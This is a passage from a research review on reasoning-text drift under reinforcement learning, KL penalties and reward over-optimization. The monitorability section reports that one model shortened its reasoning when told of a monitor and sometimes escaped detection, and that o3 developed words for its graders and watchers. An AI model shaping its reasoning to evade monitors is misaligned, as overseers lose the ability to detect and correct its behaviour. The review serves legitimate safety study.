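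**Loosening any limit on drift allows a higher reward (Theorem 3).** The best policy never gives a wrong answer. People sometimes do, so this policy assigns zero probability to some human texts, which makes its drift infinite. Any policy with finite drift therefore earns less reward than the best policy, and blending in a little of the best policy would raise its reward.

The effect can be tiny, though, and need not involve the wording. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90 percent of the time. Let a policy write right solutions exactly as people do, and wrong ones too, but make mistakes with probability $q$ instead of 0.1. Its drift is

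$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{1-q} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{q}$$

The KL divergence for the whole text is 0.37 nats at an error rate of one in a thousand, and still only 1.06 nats at one in a million. It becomes infinite only when the policy never makes a mistake. Throughout, a person could read the reasoning as easily as any human solution.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but argue that this is still drift. On a problem that people rarely solve, most human reasoning leads to a wrong answer. If a policy kept writing such reasoning but followed it with right answers, the reasoning would no longer have its ordinary meaning.

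That argument leaves out the possibility that the policy writes the rare correct solutions more often. Suppose one person in a thousand can solve a problem, and the policy writes solutions just like that person's 99 percent of the time. Its drift is about 4.6 nats, yet an expert could follow every line. The theorem also doesn't establish how much a given limit on drift would reduce reward, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested it experimentally. Their suggestion that reasoning can't be made easier to monitor without hurting performance therefore goes beyond what they have proved.

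### The experiment on grade-school math

Rewarding only correct answers allows a model's wording to drift, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift is a side effect of learning something new. If the starting model already solves some of the problems, training can make those solutions more frequent, which they call behavior sharpening. They expect little drift in this case because reinforcement learning tends to prefer solutions close to the starting model. If the model has to discover a new way to solve the problems, they expect its wording to change too.

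They tested this on GSM8K with three small pretrained models that had no instruction training. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with SFT on human-written solutions. For RLVR, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose published recipe omits the KL penalty. They kept the checkpoint from each run that scored best on 128 held-out problems.

The researchers measured legibility by how often three other small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, could guess the first model's answer from part of its chain of thought. They cut each chain after 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 percent of its length, and gave the three models the fragment without the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the first model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

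The table shows accuracy and the difference in legibility, measured as the area between the RLVR and SFT curves. A negative number means the RLVR text was harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | After RLVR (%) | After SFT (%) | Legibility difference, best versions | Legibility difference at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
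| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 79 | 63 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Qwen's starting score understates its skill. Before training, all three models tended to keep writing after they had answered, inventing new questions until they reached the length limit, and the check graded only the last answer. In another 41 percent of cases, Qwen's first answer was right but its last was graded wrong, compared with 6 percent for Llama and 2 percent for Gemma. About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement could therefore come from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and they were the two whose text became less legible.

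The changes in wording were mild. For a problem about someone with 2 fewer jewels than a friend who has 25, the RLVR-trained Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23". In another problem, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more. Gemma stated that Lily had 100 friends, then added 20 to get the correct total of 120. The reasoning text still affected the models' answers. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a chain of thought with one from another problem, the model's original answer became less probable in every case they report.

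The last column shows that differences in accuracy don't fully explain the differences in legibility. But the comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't directly measure how far either moved from its starting point. SFT taught the models to copy human solutions, a style that was probably common in the training data of the models doing the guessing. The SFT models' text could therefore be easier to guess from even if RLVR had changed the wording very little.

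The role of novelty is also uncertain, because only one of the three models was in the "familiar" group. Qwen gained 59 points on the graded answers, compared with 21 for Llama and 11 for Gemma. Yu and colleagues found that reasoning became more useful to a reader on exactly the tasks where accuracy rose more than 50 points. Qwen's text may have stayed legible because the model became good at the task, whether or not the task was familiar.

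In a second test, each model interpreted chains of thought from the four others of the same type that had received the same kind of training. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR were worse at interpreting each other's text than those trained with SFT (differences of −0.17 and −0.09), while Qwen models were better (+0.56). Sullivan and Koller conclude that each drifting run developed its own habits. If so, a second model trained on the same problems might be a poor monitor for the first. Alternatively, the SFT models may have been unusually good at interpreting each other's text because they had all copied the same solutions.

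### Is DeepSeek-R1's reasoning illegible?

The evidence on large models is less controlled, and part of it has not held up. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, often mixed random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a perfectly coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. GPT-4o graded R1's reasoning on 100 difficult science questions and gave it an average illegibility score of 4.30.

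R1 is an open model, so outside companies can run it and sell access. The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that a badly configured server had caused the gibberish. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026) repeats the test with Jose's code but a different host. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Host | Average illegibility | Scores of 7 or more (%) | Correct (%) | Partly correct (%) | Incorrect (%) |
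|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.31 | 20.3 | 36.6 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.28 | 0 | 40.5 | 30.8 | 28.8 |

No chain of thought from the second host scored above 5, and the problems GPT-4o identified in the worst three were repetition and awkward chemical notation. Both hosts apparently ran R1 with the same reduced numerical precision, so precision can't explain the difference. On the questions where the first host's reasoning had been least legible, 78 percent of its answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent of the second host's, which also suggests that the fault lay with the first host.

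Jose found this convincing. He conceded that faulty serving had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. He added that GPT-4o had also given inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

The correction removes the best evidence that R1 reasons in gibberish, but it doesn't show what happens without an anchor, because DeepSeek had trained R1 on readable examples and rewarded it for keeping to one language. R1-Zero would be a better test, but the rerun did not include it. Jose thinks the results for QwQ depend less on the host, but is not confident of this.

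### OpenAI's o3 and its successors

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, produced some of the strangest reasoning text of any widely used model. OpenAI does not normally show users the raw chain of thought, but researchers with access have published excerpts. In them, words such as "overshadow", "illusions", "disclaim" and "vantage" appear where they make no sense, sometimes in long loops. A study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning on a set of science questions as in ordinary web text.

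In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya later looked at how o3's language had changed during training. They examined versions from a period of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve capabilities, before any safety training. Odd wording was already present by the end of this period. One chain of thought contained the phrase "They can inspect vantage of conversation", and another included "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions)".

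They also found shifts in meaning that were much harder to notice. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in training but became more common, and they increasingly referred to whatever might be grading or monitoring the model from outside the scenario in the prompt. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to spot these terms because they look less out of place than "illusions" does.

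In another case, o3 used "Redwood", from the name of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, for many things connected with deception, testing or alignment. In five of OpenAI's alignment tests, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

Part of this increase occurred because o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight in general over the same period, so it used words for them more often. The change in what the same word referred to is better evidence of language drift.

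The long loops seem to have a different cause. Schoen attributes them to safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on examples of reasoning about safety rules. Schoen had expected to blame reinforcement learning, but reports that strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer before safety training than in the released model. If this explanation is right, imitation made the text worse, which the finite limit in Sullivan and Koller's second theorem does not rule out. OpenAI has released only a few transcripts from before safety training, so outsiders can't check how rare the loops were.

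Later OpenAI models have not followed a steady trend. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, which the evaluation group METR had found, that includes the line "Ear illusions." In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (2026), the testing company Apollo Research measured how many reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script:

| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script (%) |
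|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.2 (a test version) | 0.012 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55 |

The last figure is about one token in 180, or 34 times the rate for GPT-5. According to Apollo, the foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones. They appeared more often when the reasoning had already degraded into repetitive loops. The figures come from Apollo's own tests and may not match ordinary use.

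For the newest model with a detailed report, the concern has shifted from strange wording to monitorability, meaning how well someone who reads the chain of thought can detect misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that monitorability fell substantially. Astra was less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating reasoning, and better at controlling what its reasoning contained when instructed to. In one test, it shortened its reasoning disproportionately when told about a monitor, and occasionally escaped detection as a result.

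Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide necessary reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. Its control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant part of the reward graded the chain of thought directly. Reasoning can therefore become less informative to a monitor while remaining in good English.

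### Does the strange text do any useful work?

If odd text helps a model find correct answers, training that rewards those answers will reinforce it, and suppressing it will lower accuracy. If the text is a useless by-product, developers can remove it with little loss of accuracy.

The main evidence that illegible reasoning helps models answer correctly comes from Jose, who cut off chains of thought once they became too illegible and found that accuracy fell by 53 percent. But the cut may also have removed readable steps that came later, and losing those would lower accuracy even if the illegible text contributed nothing.

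In the rerun, R1 did better when its reasoning was readable, which is evidence that the gibberish was worse than normal reasoning. But nostalgebraist and Jose agreed that gibberish could still be better than stopping early. Jose had also drawn 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between the legibility of the reasoning and accuracy, although on many individual questions accuracy clearly rose or fell as legibility increased.

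Models can use text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text into a form that was illegible to humans but that other models could still use with little loss. The researchers had asked for this shorthand, though, and reinforcement learning might not produce it on its own.

Whether an odd word contributes to o3's reasoning probably depends on the word. In an informal test, nostalgebraist asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of odd words that it often uses. The model tried acronyms, letter counts and ciphers, then began looping, writing the same 14-word phrase 14 times. Schoen agrees that such loops are almost certainly useless, but points out that "watchers" and "Redwood" have recognizable meanings in context. Removing those words could remove part of the reasoning.

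Shorthand in reasoning text does not always save tokens. The blogger 1a3orn examined DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a penalty for long reasoning. In logic puzzles about animals, the model abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the names written out. If the length penalty had shaped this shorthand, it should have been shorter than the full words. The abbreviations look more like an imitation of the notes people make when they work quickly, which would have been in V3.2's pretraining data.

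### Default or accident?

Schoen thinks meanings drift by default when training rewards only the outcome and nothing else keeps the language stable. This is weaker than claiming that models will invent a new language, and it doesn't depend on the loops in o3. As evidence, Schoen cites the shifted words in o3 before safety training, R1-Zero's poor readability and the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex. CWM, a code model from Meta, is another example. Its developers wrote that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but can increase later if some successful attempts happen to contain it.

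However, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn see o3 as an unusual product of OpenAI's training setup. Reasoning models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot and others write in much more ordinary English, and several are more capable than o3. If strange text were necessary for strong performance, these models should produce it too. The odd words in GPT-5 may not be independent evidence. 1a3orn suggests that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 series partly on reasoning text from o3, in which case the later models could have picked up the words by imitation.

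Schoen replies that readable reasoning from other companies proves little unless they disclose how they trained it. They may have rewarded readable reasoning or fine-tuned on it, as DeepSeek did with R1. Anthropic is the most debated case. According to nostalgebraist, the company has said that it stopped deliberately applying reinforcement learning to the chain of thought with Claude 4.5, but still fine-tuned its models on reasoning from earlier Claudes before reinforcement learning. The reasoning stayed readable. Nostalgebraist thinks this suggests that a good starting point is enough to keep reasoning readable during reinforcement learning, while Schoen thinks it shows that even these models had been pushed toward readable English.

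Some recent models are hard to use as evidence about training on outcomes alone, because their graders were accidentally given access to the chain of thought. A grader that can see the reasoning may reward it for being clear, even if nobody intended this. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) discusses OpenAI's discovery that the language models that assigned rewards could see the chain of thought in some of its training runs for recent models. Anthropic made the same mistake with Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

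Both sides accept that o3's language changed, that the loops were useless and that a model can perform well while keeping its reasoning readable. They disagree about what would happen if a developer did nothing to keep the text readable, and there is almost no direct public evidence on this. Among large models, R1-Zero is the closest to such a case, and its best-documented fault was switching between two human languages. Words did change meaning in the versions of o3 from before safety training, but OpenAI has not published the full training recipe.

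The evidence so far suggests that some words will probably change meaning during a long training run that rewards only correct answers. There is much less reason to expect text as strange as o3's, since many models that are at least as capable do not write that way. Developers could narrow the dispute by releasing reasoning text from several points in a training run and listing every stage that graded such text or trained the model to imitate it.

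## Penalizing distance from the starting model: the KL penalty

The KL penalty, the usual anchor, subtracts a charge from the score of every text that has become more probable than it was under the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues write the penalized reward for a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the score, $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ is the starting model. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount subtracted from the score for each nat of the log-ratio. The log-ratio averaged over the policy's own texts is KL(policy || start), so training on $R$ maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times that divergence.

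### One fluent text and one gibberish text

Suppose a flawed scorer gives 2 points to a fluent text of 20 tokens and 8 points to a gibberish text of the same length. Training has raised the probability of each fluent token from 0.2 in the starting model to 0.25 in the policy, and that of each gibberish token from 0.001 to 0.4.

| Text | Score | Log-ratio (nats) | Penalized reward, $\beta = 0.1$ | Penalized reward, $\beta = 0.01$ |
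|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Gibberish | 8 | 119.8 | −4.0 | 6.8 |

The penalty drops the gibberish below the other text when $\beta = 0.1$, but the gibberish still scores far higher when $\beta = 0.01$. The penalty therefore works only if $\beta$ is large enough to outweigh the scorer's mistakes.

The penalty also depends on how far the policy has already moved from the starting model. The two are identical at the start of training, so every log-ratio is zero. If a gibberish text turned up in the first batch, it would receive its full 8 points, and the update would make it more probable. The penalty on that text would grow only as the policy became more likely to produce it.

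### The best possible policy

The penalized objective has an exact solution. Multiply each text's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why this is the best policy, solve the equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the average penalized reward:

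$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r - \beta\ln\frac{\pi}{\rho}\right] = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

In the example, the gibberish string has a starting probability of $10^{-60}$. Suppose that fluent texts worth 2 points make up a tenth of what the starting model writes. Under the best policy, the probability of the gibberish string relative to that whole group is

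$$\frac{10^{-60}}{0.1}\,e^{(8-2)/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ this is about $10^{-33}$, and at 0.05 it is still only one in 8 million. But at 0.04 the gibberish string is 1.4 million times as probable as all the fluent texts together, so a small change in $\beta$ can switch the optimum from ordinary prose to nonsense.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ outweighs any difference in starting probability, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. If several texts tie for the highest score, they keep their starting proportions. When the reward is a check of the final answer, the best policy therefore approaches the starting model's own mix of correct solutions, which are mostly in ordinary language. If $\beta$ is exactly zero, any mix of correct solutions is equally good, including one whose reasoning is entirely gibberish. Even a tiny penalty is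 therefore enough in principle to favor readable reasoning, but its effect during training can be smaller than the chance differences between batches.

### From melodies to chatbots

The method came to neural text generation from work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a small recurrent network trained on 30,000 songs to continue melodies. In its output, 63 percent of the notes belonged to excessively long repeats. They trained it further with rewards for following rules of music theory, while a frozen copy of the original network supplied the log-probability of each note. The excessive repeats almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies.

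Another version was trained on the music rules alone. The frozen copy gave that version's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 1 in 38. The network had 38 possible actions at each step, so judged against the original songs, its choices were no better than random.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) used the same penalty on chatbots, which were again recurrent networks. The chatbots learned from 14,232 recorded exchanges with people. The reward was higher when the person showed signs of enjoying the conversation, such as laughter and positive sentiment, and when the chatbot asked questions.

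Without the penalty, a bot learned to ask a question on every turn and to use all 30 of its allowed tokens, in sentences such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible English that was unusually cheerful and polite. People rated the unpenalized bot's fluency at 2.4 out of 7 and the best penalized bot's at 3.7. The penalized bots drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model they had started from but got no better quality ratings, so the reward had not captured what makes a conversation good.

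### Setting the strength of the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to pretrained language models and gave three reasons for it. The penalty rewards variety, because a policy that always writes the same text moves far from the starting model. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their story-continuation tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only style and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

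For summaries they used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. They had scaled the reward model so that its scores for the starting model's texts had a standard deviation of 1. A reward gain of one standard deviation therefore offsets the penalty for 10 nats of KL divergence at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 33 nats at $\beta = 0.03$.

How far the policy moves from the starting model depends on more than the penalty coefficient $\beta$. If the starting model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has an average score $\sigma^2/\beta$ higher than the starting model's and a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ from it. Halving $\beta$ doubles the gain in score but quadruples the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended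 at quite different distances from the starting model.

For some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after every batch. The controller subtracts the target from the measured KL divergence and divides the result by the target. It caps this relative error at 0.2 in either direction, then changes $\beta$ by a tenth of it.

With a target of 10 nats, a policy at 11 nats has an error of 0.1, so $\beta$ rises by 1 percent. A policy at 15 nats has an error of 0.5, which the controller caps at 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2 percent. At that maximum rate, $\beta$ takes 35 batches to double. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Over 24 tokens, these average 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, a tiny fraction of the distance that the "pls halp" summarizer reached.

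### Collapse and Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues argue that without a KL penalty, the training objective itself makes the policy collapse onto its highest-scoring texts, so even perfect exploration would not prevent the collapse.

Korbak's blog version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* illustrates collapse with an example adapted from Khalifa and colleagues. The reward is 1 if a text contains the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. The trained model converged on a narrow set of texts that repeat "Paris" as often as possible, even though many ordinary sentences that use the word once would earn the same reward.

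A simple calculation suggests why. If each of a text's 20 tokens has a 0.05 probability of being "Paris", the text has a 64 percent chance of containing the word. That chance rises to 88 percent at a probability of 0.1 and to 99.9 percent at 0.3, where the word appears six times per text on average. Repetition is an easy way to secure the reward, and the objective doesn't penalize it.

With a weak penalty, the best policy would instead write only texts that mention Paris, in the same relative proportions as the starting model. If one in a thousand of the starting model's texts mentions Paris, this policy's KL divergence from the starting model is only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

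Korbak and colleagues read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ acts as the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior, which is the prior updated to account for the reward. Since the penalized objective equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, training searches for the policy closest to that posterior that the network can represent. On this view, the penalty is part of the goal, which explains why the model stays fluent and varied.

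Some readers of the blog post disagreed that collapse is always bad. One argued that a system should often settle on the single best output, and that developers who want variety should put it in the reward. Another replied that if people can't give reliable feedback on complex tasks, staying close to existing text is an important protection against bad feedback. The reply matters more for degenerate text, because the top-scoring text under a flawed scorer may be nonsense, whereas a policy that wrote only the truly best answer would be monotonous but readable.

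The penalized optimum can also put most of its probability on a few texts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that this happens in common settings, such as a low $\beta$ or equal rewards for all correct answers. If the starting model writes one correct solution 99 times as often as another and both get the same reward, the optimum keeps that ratio. At $\beta = 0.01$, a difference of 0.1 in score multiplies the ratio of two texts' probabilities by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

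### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues measured how much true quality a policy gains or loses as it moves away. Human judgments at that scale would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used those as the reward. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score fitted the curve

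$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{start})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality declined less. The curve peaks at $\ln d = a/b - 1$ and returns to zero at $\ln d = a/b$. If the fit holds that far, a policy whose KL divergence is 7.4 times the value at the peak has lost all the quality it gained. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger policy was not more prone to over-optimization.

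*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, then tested the effect of adding one. The penalty made the policy settle closer to the starting model, which they call "akin to early stopping", but it did not change the true score at any given distance. It did allow a higher proxy score at the same distance, widening the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

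If this result holds generally, the penalty controls how far a policy moves from the starting model but does not steer it toward better text. The penalty would still be convenient, because nobody would have to choose when to stop training. However, the experiment measured scores, not wording. Unlike early stopping, a penalty can also reverse changes in wording that affect neither reward model's score.

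How much distance is worth allowing depends on how much human feedback the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a simplified model in which the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve. With a KL budget of $K$ nats and $M$ comparisons, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

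where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit and only adds room for over-optimization. Even with $p = 1$, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of only about 13 nats, and ten times as many comparisons add 2.3. Real responses are not independent, so these figures are not a recipe. But in experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the gains.

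### High proxy reward at a small distance

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward while staying very close to the starting model if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme ones become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

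Suppose the scorer overrates a fraction $1/t^3$ of the starting model's texts by more than $t$ points. A new policy produces those texts with probability $10/t$ and otherwise writes exactly as before. Each of those texts adds at least $t$ points, so the average proxy reward rises by about 10 points or more.

| Overrated by more than | Starting probability | New probability | KL(policy \|\| start), in nats |
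|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | one in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 points | one in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 100,000 points | $10^{-15}$ | 0.01% | 0.0024 |

The gain holds steady or grows as the distance shrinks toward zero. In the last row, the policy writes ordinary text 99.99 percent of the time, so its true quality has hardly changed. No cap on KL divergence rules out such a policy.

Light-tailed errors do not allow this. If the overrated fraction were $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require about 10 nats of KL divergence at either 100 or 1,000 points. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

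They then examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences and found none worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best sequence 1 percent of the time would gain only 0.026 points and be 13.35 nats from its starting model. Zhang, Huo and colleagues later found gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers by 16 to 26 points, but producing such text 1 percent of the time would still raise the average by only about a quarter of a point.

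A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one can't have a heavy tail. Training would also have to sample the overrated texts. Ziegler and colleagues' runs sampled 2 million texts, probably too few to include one with a starting probability of one in a billion. The theorem shows what a KL limit permits, but Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

Kwa and colleagues' results don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall even though reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a reward model's errors are not independent of quality, so that the features it overrates tend to make a text worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

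### Probable text is not always true or harmless

The penalty compares a text only with what the starting model would have written. For any two texts, the formula for the best policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\rho(y_1)}{\rho(y_2)}\,e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

A stronger KL penalty preserves the starting model's errors along with its grammar. Suppose the starting model writes a common misconception four times as often as the correct statement. If both get the same score, the misconception stays four times as probable. If the correct statement scores 0.2 points higher, it becomes almost twice as probable as the misconception when $\beta$ is 0.1, but the misconception remains more probable when $\beta$ is 0.2.

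There can be many of those errors. For example, most of the summaries that Ziegler and colleagues' starting model wrote were inaccurate. In the run with the reversed reward, the penalty kept the text fluent but did not make it any less sexually explicit.

The second experiment in *Sequence Tutor* had the same weakness. A network wrote the chemical formulas of possible drugs as strings of characters, and with the penalty it began producing simple molecules with many carbon atoms. Simple formulas are more likely to be valid and tend to score well on ease of synthesis, and carbon was already highly probable under the starting network. The molecules' drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

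### Errors in estimating the penalty

Training code can't sum over every possible text, so it estimates the KL divergence from the texts the policy has sampled. Two formulas are common, both computed token by token:

$$k_1 = \ln\frac{\pi}{\rho}, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\rho}{\pi} - 1 - \ln\frac{\rho}{\pi}$$

According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used $k_1$ for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, and DeepSeek used $k_3$ for DeepSeekMath. Both equal the true divergence on average. In the earlier example, where the probability of "oui" rose from 0.01 to 0.5, $k_1$ is −0.68 for "yes" and 3.91 for "oui", while $k_3$ is 0.30 and 2.93. Each pair averages 1.61 nats. Many developers prefer $k_3$ because it is never negative and usually varies less.

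A correct estimate of the distance can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Code can subtract the estimate from the reward, as in the formula at the start of this section, or add it to the loss, which training software differentiates and minimizes directly. The KL divergence depends on the policy in two ways, through the log-ratio of each text and through which texts the policy writes. Differentiating the estimate in the loss accounts for only the first. Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the result is usually not the gradient of the KL divergence, so training does not enforce the intended penalty.

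*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested each formula in each place on math problems, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table lists the results alongside the average pull on the log-odds of "oui" in the example, where the correct value is 1.15.

| Estimator | Where the code puts it | Average pull in the example | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | 1.15 | Stable |
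| $k_1$ | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| $k_3$ | Reward | 0.66 | Collapsed |
| $k_3$ | Loss | 0.49 | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the gradients from "yes" and "oui" cancel exactly on average, so the penalty adds only noise, whatever the value of $\beta$. With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty lowers the reward for a token that has become rarer than in the starting model, which can make it rarer still.

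GRPO normally puts $k_3$ in the loss. For each token, the average gradient of this term is that of KL(start || policy) instead of the intended KL(policy || start). KL(start || policy) mainly discourages the policy from abandoning ordinary text and does less to stop it from adding strange text, so the penalty is weakest on gibberish, which needs the most correction. If "oui" had started with a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the correct pull would have tripled to 3.45, while the pull from $k_3$ in the loss would have stayed near 0.5.

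Shah and colleagues found that putting $k_1$ in the reward, the only correct setup, also gave better results, both on math and on science questions outside the training task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, reports that nearly every implementation of GRPO still uses the biased version. It advises putting the penalty in the reward.

Stability also depends on the setting. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability with $k_3$ in models that do not write from left to right. Its method applies the formula to whole texts, where the ratio $\rho/\pi$ can become enormous. If training lowers a text's log-probability by 20 nats, the ratio is nearly 500 million. The $k_2$ estimator, which is half the squared log-ratio, gave stable training and the correct gradient.

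### When the reference model moves

A policy eventually stops moving away from a fixed reference because the added penalty would exceed the gain in score. Developers can restart progress by replacing the reference with the latest policy, as DeepSeek did every 400 updates for R1-Zero. The idea predates its use in language models. Jaques and colleagues note in *Sequence Tutor* that one of the methods they built on used the previous round's policy as its reference.

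The formula for the best policy shows what refreshing does. Suppose each phase of training reaches its optimum before the reference changes. The first phase multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, the second multiplies the result by the same factor, and after $k$ phases the policy is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\,e^{kr(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a fixed reference with a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the example with the 8-point gibberish, $\beta = 0.1$ was safe and values below about 0.044 were not. After two phases the effective $\beta$ is 0.05, which is still safe, but after three it is 0.033, and gibberish dominates. In every phase the developer would see the same $\beta$ and a moderate KL divergence from the current reference.

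If the answer check is perfect, correct texts keep their original proportions under the formula, however large $k$ becomes. But real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, and chance also shifts the wording. If "thus" happens to replace "so" in most of a policy's reasoning, a fixed reference keeps pulling the two words back toward their old balance, while a refreshed reference already contains the new balance and pulls toward that.

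Refreshing is easier to justify when developers also update the reward model with comparisons of the policy's latest texts, because labelers then have a chance to mark down text the policy has only recently begun to write. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds would add $b\,d\ln k$ to the true score if the constants in their curve stayed the same from round to round, but they had not tested this.

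## Other ways to keep a model's language natural

Instead of penalizing distance from the starting model, a developer can keep training the policy on text that people wrote.

### Continued training on human text

The negotiation bots and news summarizers described earlier both had this anchor, which adds an imitation loss to the task loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{human}}$$

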